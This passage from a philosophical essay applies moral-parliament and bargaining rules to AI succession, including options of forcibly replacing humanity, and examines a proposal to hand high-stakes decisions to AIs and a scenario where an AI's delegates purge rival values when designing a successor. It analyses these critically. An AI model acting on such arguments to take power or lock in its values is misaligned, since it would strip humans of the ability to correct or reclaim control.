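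The virtue ethicists are less of a problem, because their view of AI successors may not change the recommendation. We can't say what that view would be. But even if they all saw peaceful succession as a fine act of generosity and gave the options those same four scores, the divided future would still win with the ordinary deontologists in the parliament.

Philosophers' doubts about machine consciousness don't change the result either. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which groups have some conscious members, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned toward including future AI systems, and 27% rejected this or leaned against it. A totalist who shared these doubts would lower her scores for the three options with AI successors by roughly the same proportion. Her score for no succession would stay close to zero, because even a small chance of 10^58 happy lives is worth far more to her than the lives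 humans could have on Earth. Rescaling her scores this way doesn't affect the outcome of Nash bargaining. She might like a divided future a little more, since the humans in it are certain to be conscious.

### Should anyone adopt these shares as credences?

Bourget and Chalmers don't recommend using survey results this way. They say philosophers' views might provide some guidance if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, but that it is unclear whether it does. In *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), their paper on the 2009 survey, they had drawn an analogy with science, where we normally treat a consensus among experts as evidence. The analogy is hard to apply to normative ethics, where none of the three theories gets even 40% support.

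Even if we trust philosophers, our credence in a theory need not match the share of them who favour it. Suppose that either consequentialism or deontology is true, that we start by thinking them equally likely, and that each philosopher independently has a 55% chance of picking the true one. In the survey, 558 respondents accepted or leaned toward deontology and 532 toward consequentialism, a difference of 26. Each vote in that margin multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so the odds should be about 184 to 1 in favour of deontology. If we count only respondents who chose a single theory, the same calculation gives odds of about 410 to 1 in favour of consequentialism.

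Nobody should believe either figure, because philosophers don't judge independently. They learn from the same teachers and books, and their friends and examiners have read those books too. If a thousand philosophers had all copied one person's view, their votes together would be only as much evidence as hers alone. The share of respondents who hold a view would be exactly the right credence in it for someone who completely trusted one respondent but had forgotten which one, and hardly anybody is in that position.

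The 2009 and 2020 results give some reason to suspect that training matters a lot. Among people who answered both surveys, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points. Consequentialism was an exception, as the share of repeat respondents who chose it alone fell from 29.4% to 23.7%. Bourget and Chalmers think the generally small shifts support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Much of the change in the profession as a whole came from younger faculty.

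The respondents aren't a random sample either. Compared with their share of the profession, men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented, and specialists in non-Western and other traditions were underrepresented by about half. Correcting for gender and specialisation raises virtue ethics by about two points and lowers consequentialism by about one. But Bourget and Chalmers could only correct for differences they could measure. About 80% of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and more than half worked in the United States. Chinese or Indian philosophers who write in their own languages might give totalism a very different share.

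Counting only specialists' views wouldn't necessarily give a better answer, because specialists can differ from their colleagues for reasons other than expertise. The biggest gap Bourget and Chalmers found was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The obvious explanation is that believers are more likely to study religion, though some specialists may have been persuaded by the arguments. The survey can't show whether the belief or the specialization came first. A gap between population ethicists and other philosophers would raise the same doubt, since people who care about the far future are more likely to enter that field. On the ethics of food, 49% of specialists in normative ethics accepted or leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism, close to the 45% of all respondents who did.

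The wording and order of questions can also affect answers. Excluding other answers, 89% of respondents would divert a trolley to kill one person and save five if they saw that question before the footbridge case, compared with 78% if they saw it after. Bourget and Chalmers think an effect this strong is unusual, and the order of the footbridge and normative-ethics questions made no significant difference.

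Counting "accept" and "lean toward" answers together is a smaller problem than it seems. It gives a philosopher who is barely inclined toward consequentialism the same weight as one who is sure of it. PhilPeople offers an alternative score that gives 100 points for accepting a view, 75 for leaning toward it, 50 for a neutral answer, 25 for leaning toward a rival and 0 for rejecting it. If we treat these points as probabilities and assume that every respondent was only leaning, the totalists' share would rise from 48.8% to 49.4% in the parliament without virtue ethicists, and from 31% to 40% in the one where virtue ethicists join the deontologists. A divided future would still win both bargains.

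The survey can be used more modestly, as a warning against extreme confidence. Forced replacement becomes part of the four-option bargain only when credence in totalism exceeds 95%. Fewer than a third of the philosophers who answered lean toward any kind of consequentialism, so anyone who is 95% sure of one particular kind should be able to explain what the philosophers who disagree have missed.

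### Trying other rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online Moral Parliament Tool. Derek Shiller, who made the 2017 case for artificial replacement, is one of the tool's two developers. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains how it works. Users enter their own credences in several worldviews, and delegates for those worldviews decide how to divide a budget among charitable projects. By default, a project's value rises with the square root of the money it receives, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before, and delegates usually prefer to support several projects.

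The user also chooses the rule that turns the delegates' preferences into a decision. Besides My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, plurality voting and Nash bargaining, the options include:

- Ranked choice voting: if no option has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out and its votes go to those delegates' next choices, until one option has a majority.
- Borda voting: for each worldview, an option earns the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The totals depend on how many delegates each worldview has.
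- Approval voting: delegates approve every option that gives them at least 80% of what their favourite would, and the most approved option wins.
- Maximin: the winner is the option whose lowest score from any worldview is highest. Credences make no difference.
- Moral marketplace: each worldview spends its own share of the budget.

The tool's Nash bargaining uses the moral marketplace as its disagreement point. Rethink Priorities considers this a better model of an organisation with independent departments than of an individual. It also fits AI succession badly, because nobody can spend 24% of a budget on forced replacement. The nearest equivalent is the random-dictator lottery. With that as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining still selects a divided future in all three survey parliaments.

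We can apply the other rules to the succession scores by hand, with no negotiation before the votes:

| Rule | Every consequentialist is a totalist | Half of consequentialists are totalists | Virtue ethicists join the deontologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, plurality and ranked choice | No succession | No succession | No succession |
| Borda | No succession | Divided future | No succession |
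| Approval | Tie between peaceful succession and divided future | Same tie | Same tie |
| Maximin, expected choiceworthiness and Nash | Divided future | Divided future | Divided future |

The choice of rule matters more here than the choice of parliament. Every rule except Borda gives the same answer in all three columns, but the answer differs from rule to rule. Rules that consider only first choices or rankings tend to pick no succession, because they don't take into account that the deontologists would be nearly as happy with a divided future. The tie under approval voting depends on the 80% threshold. The deontologists score peaceful succession at exactly 0.80, so if the threshold were slightly higher, they would stop approving of it and a divided future would win alone.

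Ranked choice voting eliminates the compromise even when no delegation has a majority. With the earlier 40/20/40 credences, peaceful succession is eliminated first because it is nobody's first choice. A divided future is eliminated next, with 20 votes, although it scored at least 0.90 with every delegation. The person-affecting delegates' votes then go to no succession, which beats forced replacement by 60 to 40. Rethink Priorities gives a similar example, in which ranked choice voting eliminates an option that every voter ranks second.

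These ranking rules are also the most sensitive to how we count the survey. In the parliament without virtue ethicists, counting only philosophers who chose a single theory switches the result from no succession to forced replacement under My Favourite Theory, plurality, ranked choice and Borda. The results under approval, maximin, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining stay the same.

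## Could anyone rightly act on such a verdict for all of humanity?

Whichever rule a person uses, her parliament shows only what is appropriate given her own credences, but a decision about AI succession would bind about eight billion other people.

### One person's theories and other people's claims

In one hypothetical society of 100 people, everyone has 40% credence in totalism, 20% in a person-affecting view and 40% in deontology. In another, 40 people are certain of totalism, 20 of a person-affecting view and 40 of deontology. The average credences are the same, so a parliament built on them recommends a divided future to both societies. The first society would vote for it unanimously. In the second, 80 people would prefer something else, and each could complain that a stranger had bargained away what she believes in. Nobody could make that complaint when the totalist delegates in one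 person's own moral parliament lose.

People also have claims that don't depend on any theory they hold. A farmer who has never thought about totalism still has a claim not to lose her land. And the parliament works partly because the person using it can stipulate things about the delegates. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates are honest and believe in a lottery that never takes place, but a government that deceived its voters this way would be rigging an election.

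Public reason liberals think a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. Applied strictly, this seems to forbid every law on succession. A reasonable deontologist could reject a law that handed the future to AI minds, and a reasonable totalist could reject a permanent ban on creating them. Without either law, the outcome would depend on what AI companies chose to build, which nobody would have agreed to either.

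Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether moral uncertainty supports the principle of public justification that public reason liberals defend. They point out that theories of moral uncertainty address one individual at a time, so it is unclear whose credences a government should use. One possibility is to show each uncertain citizen that her own credences favour the principle. They tentatively conclude that governments should give public justification a lot of weight, but that high moral stakes can override it.

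For AI succession, that exception could leave the principle with little force. Barrett and Schmidt assume that we should maximise expected choiceworthiness. If totalism's multiplier is as high as 10^48, even a tiny credence in totalism could then justify going ahead without consent. They suggest that bargaining approaches may be especially worth investigating, and bargaining would at least remove the multiplier.

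### Someone still has to choose

None of this helps a minister who has to approve or refuse a licence for a new kind of AI system. If she declines to decide, the default binds everyone too. So a defender of the parliament can say that it helps her decide what to do herself, such as how to vote, what to campaign for and whether to sign. It doesn't give her any new authority. If the head of an AI company finds that her parliament favours a divided future, she has a reason to argue for one, but she still has no right to impose it.

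She could also add a referendum as an option. Suppose she expects a 70% chance that the public would choose no succession and a 30% chance that it would choose a divided future. On the scores used throughout, the referendum is worth 0.27 to the totalists, 0.86 to the person-affecting delegates and 0.985 to the deontologists. With each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, the referendum's Nash product is 0.57, compared with 0.94 for imposing a divided future.

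Those scores include no penalty for acting without consent. If the deontologists counted that as a wrong, their score for an imposed divided future would have to fall from 0.95 to about 0.27 before the referendum came out ahead. They would have to think imposing a generous settlement was nearly three-quarters as bad as killing everyone.

Someone who believes in government by consent would probably call this calculation confused, because she thinks consent limits what anyone may do with a verdict and should not be one more score for the delegates to trade. A person unsure whether she is right can give her view a credence, as Barrett and Schmidt's approach allows. But the people whose consent is missing have no reason to let that credence decide how much their claim counts.

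### Do moral credences matter at all?

Several philosophers think a moral parliament has no authority even over the person whose views it represents. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects "uncertaintism", the view that what a person should do depends on how likely she thinks various moral claims are. If uncertaintism were true, someone sure of a false moral view would be doing what she should when she acted on it, and so would not be to blame. Harman thinks people who act on terrible moral views are to blame, however sincere they are, though she admits that this claim is controversial.

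Harman's examples make her view more plausible. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should, but some conservative speeches have left him with a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, uncertaintism implies that he should break his promise. Harman says that he should teach Sue to drive and that Sue could rightly resent him if he didn't. In another example, a slaveholder named Bernard is 10% sure that it is deeply wrong to beat his slaves. Hedging would rightly lead him to stop, but Harman thinks he should stop because he knows he is beating captive people, not because he has doubts.

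On her view, which she calls actualism, what a person should do usually depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is actually true. In the extreme parliaments considered earlier, Nash bargaining gave forced replacement an 80% chance when credence in totalism was 99%. If killing people for a better future is wrong, an actualist would blame anyone who acted on that result, however carefully they had done the calculation.

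Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is a kind of wrongdoing. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds syrup but might hold arsenic. She must not use it. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is almost sure, correctly, that she may eat steak. Weatherson thinks she may go ahead, because she risks only being mistaken about ethics, whereas Carla risks poisoning people.

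He also gives a logical argument against the simplest rule for playing safe, which says that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this rule and slightly doubts that eating steak is permissible. She can then deduce that eating steak is wrong, so the rule turns her slight doubt into certainty, as it would any other.

Weatherson sets public policy aside because it rarely offers a safe option. A legislator who bans meat or abortion takes a serious moral risk by restricting people's freedom. AI succession raises the same problem, since a permanent ban on AI successors would be an enormous loss if totalism were true.

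Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, thinks we have no good way to put moral theories on a common scale. He imagines a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If we take each theory's numbers at face value, someone would have to be more than 99.99999999% sure that only average happiness matters to reject the policy. Multiplying the average by a large constant would lower that figure, but Hedden thinks any constant would be arbitrary. He suspects that every plausible theory of moral uncertainty will need a common scale. Nash bargaining is a partial counterexample because it doesn't need one, though it still can't represent an absolutist.

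Hedden also asks what purpose an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty would serve. We need an "ought" that depends on uncertainty about facts, because nobody can always know whether the pills in a bottle are painkillers or poison. But if basic moral truths can be worked out by reasoning alone, they are in principle available to everyone. A person who is unsure about them has reason to think harder, and Hedden sees no further need for a theory of hedging.

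Weatherson and Hedden both worry that moral hedging involves a bad motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith called a moral fetish. Good people care about their children, honesty and fairness, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. This objection seems weaker for AI succession than for eating steak, because someone who worries that she might wrong eight billion people may simply be worried about those people.

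### Replies to the sceptics

Sepielli (2017) replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, much as Greaves does, that people need norms they can act on. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can still try to act rightly, and a norm for acting under moral uncertainty specifies what her best try would be.

Sepielli avoids the problem raised by the case of Bob and his daughter by making rightness depend on how probable a moral claim is, rather than on how probable the agent thinks it is. Bob has some credence that women's "proper role" excludes driving. Sepielli, expressing his own credences, says the probability is about zero, so Bob's credence neither makes his refusal right nor excuses it. For the same reason, an official who imposed a succession couldn't defend herself by pointing to her credences. Her critics would judge her choice by the probabilities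 they themselves assign to the theories.

Sepielli also says that an act can be right given the probabilities of the moral theories and still be wrong according to the true one. He thinks no overall verdict combines these two judgments. So even on his view, a parliament's recommendation would not cancel the wrong done to the people it affected.

Another problem is that a person can be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Sepielli thinks the person's uncertainty at different levels may still point to the same act. Even if it doesn't, the rules she takes seriously may all rank certain options below others. Under the main way of counting the survey answers, for example, none of the rules selected forced replacement, so someone torn between them would still have guidance against force. That guidance would be less clear if she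 also took seriously an average that gave totalism a very large scale.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend comparativism, the view that a morally uncertain person should consider both how probable each theory is and how strongly it favours each option. Their later book with Krister Bykvist explains this "should", and Lloyd tentatively adopts its suggestion that a choice is appropriate if it would be rational for the decision-maker, supposing she cared about doing right and avoiding wrong.

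This avoids Harman's argument about blame, since a rational choice can still be blameworthy. But "appropriate" now means much less than "permissible". If a divided future is appropriate according to someone's moral parliament, a conscientious person with the same doubts would choose it, though it doesn't follow that anyone else must put up with it.

### Moral parliaments inside AI systems

The decision-maker might also be an AI. An online AI safety textbook proposes that AI systems could simulate a moral parliament "representing important moral views or stakeholders". It suggests that this would adapt to changes in people's values better than hard-coding them, encourage compromise over fanaticism, and make the system's reasoning more transparent.

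But seats for moral views represent one mind's uncertainty, and the designer can fill them as she thinks best. Seats for stakeholders represent people, who might reasonably want to choose their own delegates.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an "Automated Moral Parliament" with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three AI models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier edits the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory, and an evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 1. The system multiplies each score by the credence in that delegate's theory, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Despite its name, the system makes this choice by the averaging method, with every theory on the same scale.

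They tested only the evaluators, using the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. Each chatbot saw 40 answers that people had scored according to the three theories, and then scored 20 new ones. The error, measured as the sum of squared differences from the human scores, was 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the chatbots gave one score for all three theories, their errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6.

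This is a weak test, because the chatbots giving one score had seen no examples and could not match three different targets with a single number. Ouwerx and colleagues publish the human scores, and we can calculate from them that the best possible single scores would have had an error of about 2.77, lower than that of any of the three parliaments. The experiment does not show whether the delegates would reach sensible compromises, because it did not test the parts of the system meant to produce them.

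### Handing the decision to AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a much more ambitious proposal. Its author, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, thinks AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including those about distant space. First, we would need strong evidence that they were not scheming against us. They would also have to be very good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, coherent in their preferences and far more intelligent than people, and they would have to prove themselves on smaller decisions.

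His main argument is that such AIs would choose better. They could be more virtuous than we are and think faster when events moved too quickly for people. Nearly all past societies made terrible moral errors, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. He guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that an unsteered future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

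If there are moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find and follow them. If there are none, he wants them to act as a moral parliament, with seats divided according to what people would believe after ideal reflection. He supposes, for example, that 50% of people would be totalists, 30% would hold a person-affecting view and 20% would hold a critical-level view.

That parliament has no deontologists, and this changes the recommendation. If the successors live so well that the critical-level delegates agree with the totalists, Nash bargaining with illustrative numbers gives peaceful succession a product of 0.95, against 0.93 for a divided future. But under this proposal, the AIs would have to work out what eight billion people would believe after ideal reflection.

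Bentham's Bulldog argues, among other replies to the worry about consent, that nearly all future minds are likely to be digital, so keeping humans in charge would deny a say to far more beings than handing over control would. This is a serious argument if digital minds already exist, but it is weaker as a reason to create them. On a person-affecting view, minds that never exist are not denied a say, and a totalist who regrets their absence is appealing to the value of their lives, not to democracy.

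He also compares a hand-off to electing representatives and argues that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. But voters can vote their representatives out at the next election. His proposal that humans keep control of the solar system, a version of the trade between near and far space, addresses the worry better.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks letting humans overrule wiser AIs would be like giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But in chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. If there are no moral truths, AIs can still be better than us at finding compromises and predicting consequences, but not at knowing what we should want.

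Even if there are moral truths, we would need to know whether the AIs had found them. On a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed ways to improve AI philosophers, such as having AIs design the tests or training them to reason in different ways and seeing whether they converge. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy well enough for this to work.

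### A parliament that chooses its successor

As in the earlier example, an AI run by a moral parliament might build a successor that represents only some of the parliament's theories. The participant who raised this in the online discussion called it a problem of "ensemble stability".

An ordinary person doesn't face the problem in the same way, because her credences change when she meets new arguments and her delegates don't vote on how many seats they get. But an AI that designs a successor also chooses the successor's credences, so its delegates can vote on how many seats each of them will have.

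Suppose a majority can remove a delegation, and the remaining delegations keep their relative sizes. If the successor is the last one, any two delegations gain influence by removing the third. If it will build a successor of its own, they have to look further ahead:

| Delegation removed | Seats in the successor | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting (20) | Totalists 50, deontologists 50 | Neither can remove the other |
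| Deontologists (40) | Totalists 67, person-affecting 33 | Totalists remove the person-affecting delegates |
| Totalists (40) | Deontologists 67, person-affecting 33 | Deontologists remove the person-affecting delegates |

The person-affecting delegates should refuse to help either of the larger delegations, because whichever one they helped would remove them at the next opportunity. But the totalists and deontologists could remove the person-affecting delegates and then be safe from each other. The deontologists might still hesitate, because they need the person-affecting delegates' votes to defeat forced replacement when the only alternative is no succession.

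The parliament could forbid removing any delegation without its agreement. But then one delegation could block every new design that reduced its influence, and a theory would keep its seats even after everyone had seen a decisive argument against it. If seats can change in response to good arguments, someone has to judge which arguments are good, and each delegation would want a judge who favors it.

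A decision about AI succession likewise settles who will be able to object afterwards. After a forced replacement or a peaceful succession, the AI minds would make every later decision, and no human would be left to argue that humanity should have continued. If humans kept control permanently, any AI minds they created could never share it. In a divided future, both sides could still object, though the stronger side might not have to listen.

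Keeping humans in charge for now would leave the question open. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this is not obviously less risky than letting AIs hold power that might later pass to humans. But giving AIs power would be harder to reverse, because AIs much more capable than us would return it only if they chose to, whereas humans who changed their minds could hand power to capable AIs at any time.

He does want an early hand-off to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, and he wants AIs trained to worry about locking in their values. But the legal process would be needed most if that training failed, and AIs with the wrong values would have little reason to obey it.
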